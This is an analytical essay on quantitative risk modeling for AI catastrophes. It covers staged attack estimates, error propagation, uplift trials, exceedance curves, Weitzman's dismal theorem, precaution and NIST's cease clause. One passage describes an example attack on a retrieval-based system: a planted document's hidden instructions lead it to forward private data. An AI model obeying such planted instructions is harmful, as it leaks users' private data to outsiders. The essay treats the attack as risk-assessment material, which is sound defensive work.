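The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the landmark study of this kind in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees. An *event tree* starts from an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

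### An attack in four stages

Suppose an assessor wants the yearly chance that a group uses an AI model to help carry out an attack that kills a million people. The assessor first fixes the scenario, then splits it into stages and estimates each one (all the figures are invented):

| Stage | Estimate | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups capable of trying | 200 | – |
| Groups that make an attempt in a given year | 1% | 2 attempts |
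| Attempts that succeed | 2% | 0.04 successes |
| Successes that reach catastrophic scale | 5% | 0.002 catastrophes |

The result is a chance of about 0.2 percent a year. Each percentage is conditional, so it applies only to cases that got through the previous stage. For example, the 5 percent is a share of successful attacks, so an assessor who estimated it as a share of all attempts would get the wrong answer.

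The same stages give a distribution of losses. If the other 95 percent of successful attacks kill 50 people each, a year has about a 96 percent chance of no deaths, a 4 percent chance of 50 and a 0.2 percent chance of a million. The smaller attacks account for about 2 expected deaths a year and the catastrophe for 2,000. A register that listed only the most likely result of a successful attack would show 50 deaths.

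Splitting the event into stages also lets the assessor use different evidence for each one. Police records may help estimate how often attempts occur, and laboratory trials may help estimate how often they succeed. The assessor can also see how much a safeguard would reduce the risk, since halving the success rate would halve the chance of catastrophe.

### How the errors multiply

All four estimates are uncertain, so each one needs a range. Suppose the assessor is 95 percent sure that each true value lies within a factor of three of its estimate. The range is then 67 to 600 for the number of capable groups and 0.33 to 3 percent for the share of them that make an attempt.

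If all four estimates were too high by a factor of three, the true chance would be about 0.0025 percent a year. If all four were too low by the same factor, it would be about 16 percent. But independent errors partly cancel, because they are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. On a logarithmic scale, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, so four equal errors make a total error twice as large as each one. Doubling an error on a logarithmic scale squares the factor it represents, so the threefold errors combine into a ninefold error in either direction, giving a range of about 0.02 to 1.8 percent a year.

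When a model has more stages or less regular ranges, analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer randomly draws a value for each stage from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The sorted results form the distribution.

The range's rating depends on the scale. On SP 800-30's scale for accidents, the whole range is "very low". On the scale of Gipiškis and colleagues, most of it is in the lowest level, but the top end crosses the 1 percent boundary into the next. On a logarithmic scale with tenfold levels, it overlaps three levels, from "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" up to "1 in 100 to 1 in 10", so an assessor still can't honestly pick one after all this work.

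As with other wide ranges, the central estimate understates the expected loss. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average chance is about 0.37 percent, nearly twice that estimate, and expected deaths from the catastrophe rise from 2,000 to about 3,700 a year.

### A version of the method for AI

An engineer can diagram a power grid's generators, breakers and lines and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided into components like these. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with features of the whole system and its surroundings. It sorts them into four groups: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about dangerous fields), affordances (what it has access to), and impact domains (where harm could end up).

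Assessors go through the features on the list one at a time. They hold the others fixed, imagine the feature at the highest level plausible for the system, and ask which harms become possible. For reasoning ability, for instance, they ask at what level the system could manipulate people or deceive them strategically. They look for harm both from the system's mistakes and from things it does too well, then check whether pairs of features are more dangerous together than apart.

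Next, assessors trace a path from the feature to the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system can add outside documents to its own store of reference material. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question and forwards private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Assessors can build such a path forward from the feature or backward from the leak, and doing both helps them catch paths they would otherwise miss.

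The method favors breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems sensible when the largest errors may come from scenarios nobody considered, although it can leave the analysis of any one path thin.

#### The example on its scales

For each scenario, assessors choose one of six harm severity levels, from HSL-1 (marginal but not trivial) to HSL-6 (globally catastrophic). They also choose one of nine likelihood levels. LL-8 runs from even odds to 1 in 10, the levels below it fall by powers of ten, with some spanning more than one, and LL-0 is for anything less likely than one in a trillion. A spreadsheet then looks up the pair in a fixed table and returns a risk level from 0 to 9.

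Suppose the assessor treats the million-death attack as globally catastrophic and enters HSL-6. If the levels just below LL-8 also each span a factor of ten, a 0.2 percent chance is LL-6. But the range from 0.02 to 1.8 percent extends from LL-5 to LL-7, so three cells of the table are defensible. If the assessment covers ten years instead of one, the central estimate is about 2 percent, which is LL-7.

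This matrix is better than most. It has enough low likelihood levels to separate one in a thousand from one in a billion. The table assigns a risk level directly to each pair of labels, so nobody has to multiply them. A team with several scenarios for one group of features takes the highest risk level among them, so mild scenarios can't offset a severe one.

However, taking the highest risk level ignores how the chances of separate scenarios add up. Sixty independent scenarios with a 0.2 percent chance each get the same risk level as one such scenario. A careful reader would notice this from a second output, which counts the scenarios in each cell.

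Other faults of ordinary matrices remain. The final number is still ordinal. There are 54 combinations of severity and likelihood but only ten risk levels, so at least one level has to cover six or more combinations. HSL-6 is the highest severity level, so it covers both human extinction and every lesser event that counts as globally catastrophic.

Assessors make independent estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ a lot, and then adopt the highest estimate that survives the discussion. Wisakanto and colleagues do this to prevent underestimates, which is reasonable when the risk is catastrophic. But it makes the result depend on the size of the team, because once the discussion is over, an extra assessor's estimate can only raise the final figure or leave it unchanged.

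The tool was an alpha version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. Experts from other high-risk fields who had reviewed it liked how it breaks scenarios into parts, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. Their approval is some evidence that people can use the method, but little evidence about whether its estimates are accurate.

### Models of cyberattacks

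Cybersecurity analysts use a similar quantitative method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). They estimate how often attackers try, what share of attempts succeed, and how much each breach costs, then combine these estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation. If a hospital group faces 40 attempted break-ins a year, of which 1 percent succeed at an average loss of $5 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year (again, invented figures).

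AI could change all three inputs. If it raised each by 50 percent, the expected loss would go up by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, to $6.75 million. An assessor who asked only whether AI makes break-ins more likely to succeed would find a 50 percent increase and miss most of the change.

Jackson and colleagues think FAIR and related frameworks can't handle attacks involving AI well as they stand, because their designers assumed human attackers with fairly stable abilities. The frameworks don't account for an AI system that attacks on its own, and they don't link specific AI capabilities to specific steps of an attack.

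Jackson and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI risk organization SaferAI, compare two proposals for filling this gap. One estimates the risk of specific scenarios, and the other uses networks of linked probabilities to help set limits on risk. They focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some cases of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is.

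### One input, measured in a laboratory

The 2 percent success rate in the four-stage example depends partly on how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers call this help *uplift*, and they have measured something close to it.

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site recruited 153 novices. It randomly assigned some to use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off and the others to use only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. One of the researchers explained the study's purpose in a post published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner do the physical work.

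In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 5.2 percent of the AI group completed all the core tasks (4 of 77 people), compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (5 of 76). According to the paper, this result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, although there were signs that AI modestly helped with individual tasks.

The researchers combined the results from individual tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the example, these numbers raise the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.2 percent to 0.28 percent, with a range from 0.15 to 0.52 percent. The trial's results are therefore consistent with anything from AI lowering the risk by about a quarter to AI raising it to 2.6 times its original level.

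The interval is wide for a randomized trial, but at less than twofold either way, it is narrower than the four guesses, which were threefold each. Including it widens the range for the whole example only slightly, from ninefold to about tenfold.

The interval widens quickly if the attack requires several such tasks. Suppose an attacker must complete three in a row, the uplift is the same for each, and each chance of success is low enough to be multiplied by the uplift without exceeding 100%. The combined uplift is then 1.4³, or about 2.7, with an interval from about 0.4 (0.74³) to 18 (2.62³). The trial is therefore consistent both with AI cutting the danger by more than half and with AI multiplying it by 18. The direct comparison of people who finished the sequence includes only nine people, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

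The answer also depends on the kind of task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI did much better than those with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. An assessor who took the uplift figure from this study would get a much higher likelihood estimate than one who took it from the laboratory trial.

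Any figure from mid-2025 may also be out of date. Homeland Security Newswire describes an analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, who read transcripts from the Active Site trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. A more accurate model could help novices more if wrong answers were part of what held them back, but it would make less difference if they mostly lacked manual skill.

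A larger trial would narrow the interval. If 6 percent of novices succeed without AI, researchers need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 12 percent. That is more than four times the size of the Active Site trial, which took a summer of laboratory work.

Common methods would also help, since studies can differ in their tasks, participants and safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published on November 24 and open for comment until February 22, is an attempt to establish them ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the government's term). Better measurements of uplift would improve the estimate for one stage, but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how many groups are capable or what share of them make an attempt.

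### Where the model itself can be wrong

Besides the uncertainty in the table's numbers, Jackson and colleagues describe problems with the table itself, which can add more uncertainty than any of the ranges.

Classical PRA requires analysts to specify in advance how a system can fail. They can usually do this for a reactor, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings where nobody can list every failure. Leaving a scenario out of the model amounts to giving it a probability of zero. The four-stage example's range of 0.02 to 1.8 percent therefore doesn't account for a lone attacker or for an AI agent that does harm without being asked to. Similarly, a small calculated risk doesn't account for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. But adding scenarios can make the total too high if they overlap. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large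 catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries, so an assessor who added up their probabilities would count some harms twice.

People also disagree about the structure of a scenario. A second modeler might add two stages to the example, in which attackers must get past the companies that screen DNA orders and avoid the police. If attackers have a 50 percent chance of passing each stage, the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.05 percent. This is an improvement if the 2 percent success rate ignored those obstacles. If the rate already included them, the more detailed model counts them twice and its estimate is too low by a factor of four.

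The most technical problem is dependence between steps. Suppose that 10 of the 200 groups are much more capable than the rest, and that every group is equally likely to make an attempt:

| | 190 weak groups | 10 strong groups | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Successes that reach catastrophic scale | 3% | 43% | 5% |

The averages match the original estimates, so an assessor who multiplied them would again get 0.2 percent a year. But the few strong groups carry out just over half of the successful attacks, and their successes are more likely to become catastrophes. Calculating the two kinds of group separately gives 0.96 percent, almost five times as much. The correct figure for the last stage was about 24 percent because strong groups are a larger share of the groups that succeed than of all groups.

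The assessor's errors can depend on one another too. If AI turns out to be more useful to attackers than expected, more groups will be capable of an attack, more will try and more will succeed, so several estimates will be too low at once. If all four errors are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel out and the range widens from ninefold to 81-fold in either direction.

A *Bayesian network* can represent such links. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its causes, so the chance of catastrophic scale could depend on whether the group is strong or weak. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage over simpler models, including some FAIR-style ones, that treat the variables as independent or nearly so. But someone must supply 1,024 probabilities for a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes, and Jackson and colleagues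 add that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts at all.

### What explicit assumptions allow

Modelers can reply that every estimate of a catastrophe depends on assumptions about scenarios, structure and dependence, including the estimate of an assessor who writes "very low" in a matrix. In a model, other people can see these assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record the steps of each path, the evidence and its quality, the main assumptions, and how much the result would change if those assumptions were wrong. Someone who thinks that 6 percent of attempts would succeed can replace the 2 percent and see that the yearly chance rises to 0.6 percent, whereas they could only say that they disagree with a rating of "very low".

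The assessor can also test some of the assumptions long before a catastrophe. The example predicts two attempts a year. If that rate is right and attempts are visible and occur at random, the chance of seeing none in a year and a half is only about 5 percent, so a gap that long would be a reason to lower the estimate. The same check would take 75 years for the predicted rate of successes and 1,500 years for the rate of catastrophes.

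This reply is convincing for the early stages of a scenario but much weaker for the later ones. It also doesn't help with missing scenarios, because nobody can check an assumption that isn't written down, although an outside reader of a written model may notice a gap. The attempts would also have to be visible, because if a group quietly gave up after six months, the record would look the same as if it had never tried.

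Decision-makers may see only the central number, so the register entry should include the range, a strength-of-knowledge rating and the four stages behind the estimate.

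## Rules for ranking: expected loss, tail risk and cost of response

Even an organization with good numbers for every likelihood and severity would need a rule for combining them. Consider a risk that kills exactly one person every year, and another that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected loss of one death a year, so a manager who ranks by expected loss will treat them as equal.

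One argument for this is that a death is just as bad for the victim however many other people die. Another starts from what each person would choose. If both risks threaten the same 10 million people at random, everyone has a one in 10 million chance per year of dying from each. Suppose the government can afford either to remove the first risk or to cut the death toll of the second from a million to 100,000. A government that gave extra weight to large disasters would probably choose the second option, although the first would reduce everyone's chance of dying by slightly more.

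The main argument for ranking the rare disaster higher is that a million deaths at once do more damage than a million separate ones, because hospitals and food supplies may fail and there may be too few survivors nearby to help. That is a reason to raise the severity estimate and keep ranking by expected loss. If the wider damage is as bad as another million deaths, the expected loss doubles, and the disaster ranks first without any special weight. Giving it a thousand times the weight would require evidence of much more damage than that, or an argument that society should avoid large gambles even after counting all the harm. The permanence of some losses might justify avoiding such gambles, but size alone seems a weaker reason.

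### Risk as a curve

Multiplying probability by damage equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) therefore preferred to call risk "probability *and* consequence". Their paper, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gives a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of description, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

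They also added an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Analysts can estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. That fact rules out very little for AI, because the record is short and the systems keep changing.

To draw the set as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, at each level, adds up the chances of everything at least that bad. The result is an *exceedance curve*, which safety engineers call an FN curve when the damage is a number of deaths. They can then draw a limit on the same graph. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the general form:

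P(at least *n* deaths in a year) ≤ *C* / *n*^α

*C* sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. On logarithmic axes, the line is straight with a slope of −α. At a slope of −1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely, so the limit is neutral between one large accident and many small ones with the same total deaths. At a slope of −2, the larger accident must be a hundred times less likely.

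The Dutch criterion for major industrial hazards used *C* = 0.001 and a slope of −2. The table applies it to an invented chemical plant and compares it with a neutral line that starts at the same point. All frequencies are per 10 million years.

| Accident | Deaths | Expected number of accidents | Accidents with at least this many deaths | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
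| Fire | 1 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Explosion | 10 | 45 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Toxic cloud | 100 | 5 | 5 | 100 | **1** |

The plant stays within the neutral limit everywhere but exceeds the Dutch one because of the toxic cloud. Over the whole period, fires would kill 4,950 people and toxic clouds 500. An operator who aimed only to meet the Dutch limit would deal with the clouds first, although preventing the fires would save nearly ten times as many lives.

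The slope greatly changes how the two risks from the start of the section compare. On the neutral line, each exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000. On the Dutch line, the yearly death still exceeds it by a factor of 1,000, but the million-death disaster exceeds it by a factor of a billion. Extending the Dutch line that far turns a modest aversion to large accidents into an overwhelming one, and nobody designed it for disasters of that size.

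A second Dutch formula has a similar effect. A government advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the expected number of deaths plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the number varies from year to year. This total is 1 for the risk that kills one person every year, because the standard deviation is zero, and about 3,001 for the rare disaster, which has a standard deviation of about 1,000.

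Regulators disagree about whether to add such weights. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers it intolerable for the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people to exceed one in 5,000 a year. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE treated this criterion as a point on a line with a slope of −1 and told inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths, because research had cast doubt on explicit extra weights for large accidents. At 1,000 deaths, the British line allows a yearly chance of one in 100,000 and the Dutch line one in a billion. However, the British line marked the top of the tolerable range, while the Dutch one was a reference value that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons.

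The Dutch government has not been consistent either. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch safety policy, its industrial criteria gave extra weight to large accidents, while its cost-benefit analyses of flood defences counted every death equally. On January 1, 2024, national rules replaced the industrial curve with zones around hazardous sites for fire, explosion and toxic clouds (Post, 2023, *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid*). But the province of South Holland wrote the old reference value into its own rules.

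Exceedance curves don't always produce a ranking. If one design has more small accidents and another has more large ones, their curves cross, and neither risk is simply bigger. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce each curve to a single number by deciding how bad each level of damage is, but they warn that this discards a lot of information. They would rather show a decision-maker both curves and the difference in cost.

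### When the expected loss has no limit

The slope of a risk's own curve also determines how much of the expected loss comes from extreme events. If the slope is −2, each tenfold band of severity adds a tenth as many expected deaths as the band below, so larger disasters soon add little to the total. If the slope is −1, each band adds the same number, so the total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger disasters, and it is infinite if severity has no upper limit.

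In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how this could happen even to a careful analyst with plenty of data. He called the result the *dismal theorem*. It concerns *fat-tailed* uncertainty, in which probability shrinks relatively slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

Let *c* be future consumption (what people have to live on), with today's level set at 1. Let *M* be how much consumption people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. They would give up more if they expected to be poor, so *M* is proportional to *c*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If a disaster divides consumption by e^*x*, *M* is multiplied by e^(η*x*).

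The probability of such a disaster gets smaller as *x* increases, but how fast depends on how widely outcomes can vary. People have to estimate that spread from a limited number of observations. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty makes the probability shrink only like 1/*x*^*m*, where *m* increases with the amount of knowledge. The table uses η = 2, the value Weitzman used, and an invented *m* of 10:

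| *x* | Consumption left | Growth in *M* | Relative probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 14% | 55 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 490 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 240 quadrillion | 1 in 10 trillion | 23,000 |

At first the falling probability outweighs the growing value of consumption, so the product gets smaller. Beyond *x* = 5 the reverse is true, and the product increases forever. More data would raise *m* and move the turning point further out, but wouldn't remove it. If people knew the spread exactly and outcomes followed a bell curve, the probability would fall fast enough to outweigh the growing value of consumption.

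The last rows are absurd as economics, because everyone would be dead long before consumption fell that far. Weitzman therefore set a floor under consumption at the point where civilization ends. The floor depends on λ, a measure of how much people would pay to reduce the chance of that end. In symbols, the theorem is

lim(λ→∞) E[*M* | λ] = ∞

where E[*M* | λ] is the expected value of *M* for a given λ. The expected value is finite for any particular λ, but it grows without limit as the worst outcome gets worse. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows λ. With η = 2, a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1 percent. Moving from one to the other makes *M* at the floor about 100 times larger. An analyst who ranked an AI catastrophe this way could get almost any answer by changing a number for which there is hardly any evidence.

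William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that fat tails alone don't produce this result. In his simpler model, the expected value of *M* is finite as long as risk aversion is less than *k* + 1, where a low *k* means a fat tail. He estimated *k* from large falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the large falls and 2.4 for those of more than 70 percent. With those estimates, the expected value would be infinite only if risk aversion were above 5.2 or 3.4, respectively, and Weitzman's own figure was 2.

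This evidence is reassuring about wars and depressions but less so about a catastrophe that hits every country at once, because the countries in the data could trade with others and receive aid.

Nordhaus also proposed a way to test whether extreme events dominate a decision. Suppose a city decides how far buildings must be from a fault based on the earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then repeats the analysis for the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes. If the required distance stops changing, the city can ignore anything rarer, but if it keeps growing, the rarest earthquakes are determining the policy. An AI developer could test its risk register the same way by ranking the risks with harms capped at a thousand deaths, then a million, then extinction. If the order changes each time, executives should know that the ranking depends on the cap.

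Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a clear case where the theorem applies, in climate change or elsewhere. But he took the possibility seriously, and listed "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids and financial meltdowns as events that deserve attention.

### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Nordhaus pointed out a strange consequence of Weitzman's assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, even if that chance is one in 10^1,000,000.

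Pascal's mugging is a more general version of this problem. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for $100 and threatens to kill everyone on Earth if you refuse. You put the chance that he can and will do it at one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, refusing leads to 0.008 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, you should pay up to $80,000. So you hand over the $100, and the next stranger can make the same threat. If you lower your estimate of the probability, he can threaten more people, such as everyone who will ever live.

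One reply is to limit the loss assigned to any outcome. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. A limit stops the mugger from raising the stakes forever, but it doesn't help with his first threat unless it is well below eight billion deaths. A limit that low would recreate the problem with short severity scales, which give the same top score to catastrophes of very different sizes.

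You could also believe the mugger less as his threat gets bigger. Very few people could kill a billion others, so someone who claims that power is probably lying. If the probability falls faster than the harm grows, larger threats have smaller expected losses. This works well against strangers with implausible stories, but the probability of a real disaster may not fall that fast. Because an engineered virus spreads by itself, one that kills ten million people could be much less than ten times harder to make than one that kills a million.

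Others would ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. SP 800-30 permits something similar. As with rating scales, a company could get below the cutoff by dividing a risk into many pathways, so the cutoff has to apply to the total probability of the outcome. Even then, if 10,000 companies each ran a one in two billion risk of the same catastrophe, every company could ignore it while the world faced a one in 200,000 chance.

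For an organization, the most useful reply is to ask whether paying would change the probability of a disaster. Nothing suggests that giving the stranger $100 makes one less likely, and someone with his powers might just as well punish people who pay. If those possibilities cancel out, paying doesn't reduce the expected loss. A safeguard such as screening orders for synthetic DNA is different, because we know how it would stop some attacks.

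None of these replies is needed if the probability isn't tiny, which is what the Delphi panel believed about AI catastrophes.

### A precautionary rule and its costs

People who distrust these calculations often turn to the precautionary principle, which Haugen and Rausand list among the common principles for deciding which risks to accept in *Risk Assessment*. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But this doesn't determine which measures to take.

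A precise rule has to specify a level of harm, a standard of evidence and an action. For example:

> If reviewers can describe a plausible way for a model to kill more than a million people, the developer must not release it until they agree that the yearly chance of this happening is below one in a million.

This rule still uses a probability, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Weitzman thought the dismal theorem supported a "generalized precautionary principle" when losses have no clear limit.

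The usual objection is that precaution has risks of its own. Suppose the model would save 1,000 patients a year. If the true yearly chance of the million-death disaster is one in 10,000, releasing the model would cause 100 expected deaths a year, far fewer than it would prevent, but the rule still forbids it. If the true chance is one in 100, releasing the model would cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the rule is right to forbid it.

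When reviewers can't tell which estimate is right, they can compare the two possible errors. Wrongly holding the model back loses 900 lives a year, while wrongly releasing it loses 9,000. Holding it back is therefore better unless the lower estimate is more than ten times as likely as the higher one. This argument supports caution here, but it relies on comparing expected losses, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

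Kaplan and Garrick responded to a related argument about nuclear power. Critics of the 1975 reactor study argued that it could never list every accident, so society should not build reactors. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list would be incomplete but rejected the conclusion, because any alternative would need its own risk analysis, which would be just as incomplete. Similarly, an AI company that holds back a model might leave the market to a less careful competitor. But the unknown risks of the alternatives may not be equally large, since there are probably fewer ways for a delay of a few months to cause a million deaths than for a release to do so.

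### Ranking responses instead of risks

A perfect ranking of risks would still not show an organization how to spend its money. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and two safeguards to choose from, with all the figures in millions of dollars:

| Risk | Expected loss | Cost of safeguard | Loss removed | Loss removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 100 | 10 | 5 | $0.50 |
| Rated low | 20 | 2 | 10 | $5.00 |

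A manager who starts with the high risk spends the whole budget to remove a loss of 5, while one who starts with the low risk removes a loss of 10 and has 8 left in the budget. This is why Cox argues that organizations can't allocate resources effectively using risk matrix categories. Neither the categories nor the exact expected losses include what a response costs or how much loss it would remove.

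Even with a larger budget, the first safeguard looks like a bad purchase, because it costs $10 million and prevents $5 million of loss. But an operator might still have to buy it under HSE's guidance, because operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit for risks close to intolerable, so the size of a risk affects how much an operator must pay for each unit of reduction. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so at the upper limit an operator would have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death prevented.

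Ranking safeguards by loss removed per dollar works only if they don't affect one another. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) criticizes the formula "threat × vulnerability × consequence" partly because it omits how much risk different combinations of actions would remove. Suppose a developer can afford two of three equally expensive safeguards. Monitoring its agents would remove a loss of 10, restricting their network access would remove 9, and vetting staff would remove 5. If monitoring and network restrictions mostly stop the same incidents, together they might remove only 11, while monitoring and vetting would remove 15, even though vetting removes the least on its own.

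Attackers can also change their plans. Brown and Cox point out that an estimate of where terrorists will strike can become wrong if the terrorists learn of it and choose another target. A developer estimating the benefit of blocking one kind of misuse should therefore subtract any harm attackers would cause by switching to another.

The "available resources or methods" clause in Manage 1.2 belongs in a ranking of responses. If an organization also uses it to lower the rating of the risk, a catastrophe with no good treatment will look like a small risk, and the organization will have no reason to look for a treatment.

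Keeping separate lists of risks and responses is safer. The risk at 100 then stays above the risk at 20 and still gets executives' attention, while the $2 million safeguard comes first among the responses. The list of responses should include not building or not releasing the system, which is an option for many AI risks, though it means giving up the system's benefits. If the list contains only technical fixes, a catastrophe can look untreatable even though the organization could have avoided it.

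Nordhaus makes a similar point about extreme events. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they make no difference to the choice of policy, however much of the expected loss they account for. A risk should dominate spending only to the extent that spending can reduce it.

### When research should come first

Sometimes the best response to a risk is to find out more about it. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard, because a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows it is there. In economics, the *value of information* is the amount someone should pay to learn a fact before making a decision.

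Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an AI agent has a flaw that will cause $100 million in damage this year, and otherwise it is harmless. A fix costs $10 million, and a study could show beforehand whether the flaw exists.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $5 million |
| Fix it now | $10 million |
| Study it, then fix it only if the flaw exists | $0.5 million plus the cost of the study |

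Without the study, the company should do nothing and accept an expected loss of $5 million. The study is therefore worth up to $4.5 million. If it would miss a real flaw one time in five, it is still worth up to $3.6 million.

A well-understood storm with a 5 percent chance of doing $100 million in damage has the same expected loss. But if nobody can find out in advance whether the storm will come, researching it is worth nothing. Poor knowledge can therefore be a good reason to study a risk before others of the same size, even when it is not a reason to spend more on safeguards.

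Research is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. The company wouldn't buy a $150 million fix even if it knew the flaw was real. If the fix cost $100,000, the company should buy it without a study, because a study could save at most $95,000. Likewise, a larger trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work has value for a developer that would tighten its safeguards if the trial found a large effect, but not for one that would keep the same safeguards whatever the result.

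If the agent stays in use during a six-month study, the damage may happen before the results arrive. The company therefore has to either add that expected loss to the cost of the study or suspend the agent until the results are in. The case for suspension is stronger when the harm would be irreversible.

By this reasoning, following NIST's instruction in Measure 1.1 to measure the most significant risks first can waste effort, because a large risk that everyone already understands may need a safeguard rather than more measurement.

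## Treating catastrophic and irreversible outcomes separately

NIST already has one rule for catastrophes that doesn't depend on ranking. In the chapter on framing risk, NIST states that when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Such a level of risk exists, for example, when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

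This cease clause applies to each system separately. Under Manage 1.2, by contrast, an organization ranks its documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, so each risk's priority depends on the others on the list. A company with two intolerable systems could use Manage 1.2 to decide which to work on first, but under the clause it should stop both.

### When a catastrophic risk is "present"

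Unlike an imminent impact or a harm that is already occurring, a catastrophic risk is only a possibility. NIST doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be before the clause applies, and the word "present" can be read in at least three ways.

Read literally, NIST's guidance to stop development when catastrophic risks are present would apply to every developer of an advanced model. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, so some risk exists whenever the probability is above zero, and nobody can prove that the chance of catastrophe is zero. NIST almost certainly did not mean this, since it warns in the same passage that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive.

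The word "unacceptable" could instead limit the clause to catastrophic risks that are too large to accept. Each organization would then decide when the clause applies, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organization. A company would have to stop only after deciding that it should, and it could avoid the clause by raising its tolerance. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people haven't resolved how to set tolerances for AI.

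On a third reading, "present" describes the source of the danger. People leave a building with a gas leak even though it probably won't explode that night, because the gas is there. Similarly, a catastrophic risk would be present once a model had the ability and access to cause a catastrophe and no reliable safeguard prevented it. This reading seems the most useful because assessors can test a model's abilities, access and safeguards without knowing the probability of disaster. It also fits the words "until risks can be sufficiently managed", since the risk would no longer be present once a good enough safeguard was in place. However, someone still has to decide how much ability is too much and how reliable a safeguard must be.

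Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. Under the literal reading, the company should stop, while under the tolerance reading it should stop only if it finds that chance unacceptable. Under the gas-leak reading, the answer depends on why the chance is so low. The company can continue if three tested safeguards would all have to fail, but it should stop if nothing would prevent the model from causing the deaths and people merely expect that it won't try.

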